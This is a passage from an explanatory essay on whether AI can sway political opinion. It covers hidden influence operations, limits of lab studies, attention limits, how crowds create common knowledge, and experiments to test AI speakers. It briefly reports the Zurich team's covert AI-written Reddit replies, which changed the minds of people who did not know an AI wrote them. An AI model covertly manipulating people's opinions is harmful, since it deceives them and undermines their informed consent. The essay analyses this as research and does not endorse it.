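Another reply is that successful uses may stay hidden. A partner at Vector Political told NPR that clients don't want publicity, partly because they don't want to share their methods. Foreign operations have stronger reasons for secrecy, and the ones OpenAI catches may be the clumsiest. The possibility of secrecy is a good reason to be uncertain, but it isn't evidence of hidden successes, because it could explain any lack of evidence.

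Laboratory tests may also understate what AI can do, because ethical rules stop researchers from letting models lie freely or manipulate people. Linch considers the Zurich team's covert replies on Reddit more realistic for that reason. Those replies changed the minds of people who weren't paid participants, but those people had asked for opposing arguments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention.

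Tadepalli and Simon are probably right that attention limits AI's influence today. That doesn't show AI is worse than people at winning attention, because human volunteers also send texts that nobody answers. A campaign could compare the two by having people write half of its opening messages and AI the other half, assigning the messages to voters at random, and counting the replies to each kind. To learn whether those replies led to changed opinions, it would also need to survey everyone it texted and a group it didn't text.

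### What a crowd adds

A speech to a thousand people differs from a thousand private conversations because listeners hear each other laugh, clap or fall silent, and can tell which points other people find convincing. This can help a speaker if the audience is already starting to agree, or hurt them if their best joke gets no response.

A crowd also creates common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows something and knows that everybody else knows it too. Suppose 200 tenants share a landlord who won't repair the heating, and each will withhold rent only if at least 100 others do. A chatbot could convince all 200 in private that a rent strike is justified, and they might still all pay because none of them knows what the others will do. If they meet and a speaker asks for a show of hands, everyone who raises a hand can see that enough others have too.

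An AI system could instead collect the pledges privately and announce the total, but the tenants would have to trust its figure, whereas at the meeting they can count the raised hands themselves. That advantage comes more from the meeting than from the speaker, so a robot on the platform could also ask for a show of hands, if the tenants had come to hear it.

People often attend a rally because they belong to the group holding it, so they might be more likely to come if the speaker belongs to it too. A tenant who has spent the winter without heating can honestly say "we" to other tenants. An AI can't honestly claim that membership, but it can help a speaker who has it write speeches and attract an audience. KSL reports that many consultants already use AI to draft speeches, and that Zohran Mamdani, now mayor of New York City, used chatbots to organise volunteers and attract social media influencers.

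Project Debater and the robot preacher Mindar both spoke to people gathered in one room, but neither test separated the effect of the crowd from that of the speech. Researchers could do this by having some people listen to an AI speaker on their own and others hear the same speech in a full hall. A human speaker could give the speech under both conditions for comparison. Researchers could then invite everyone to a second meeting and count how many from each group came.
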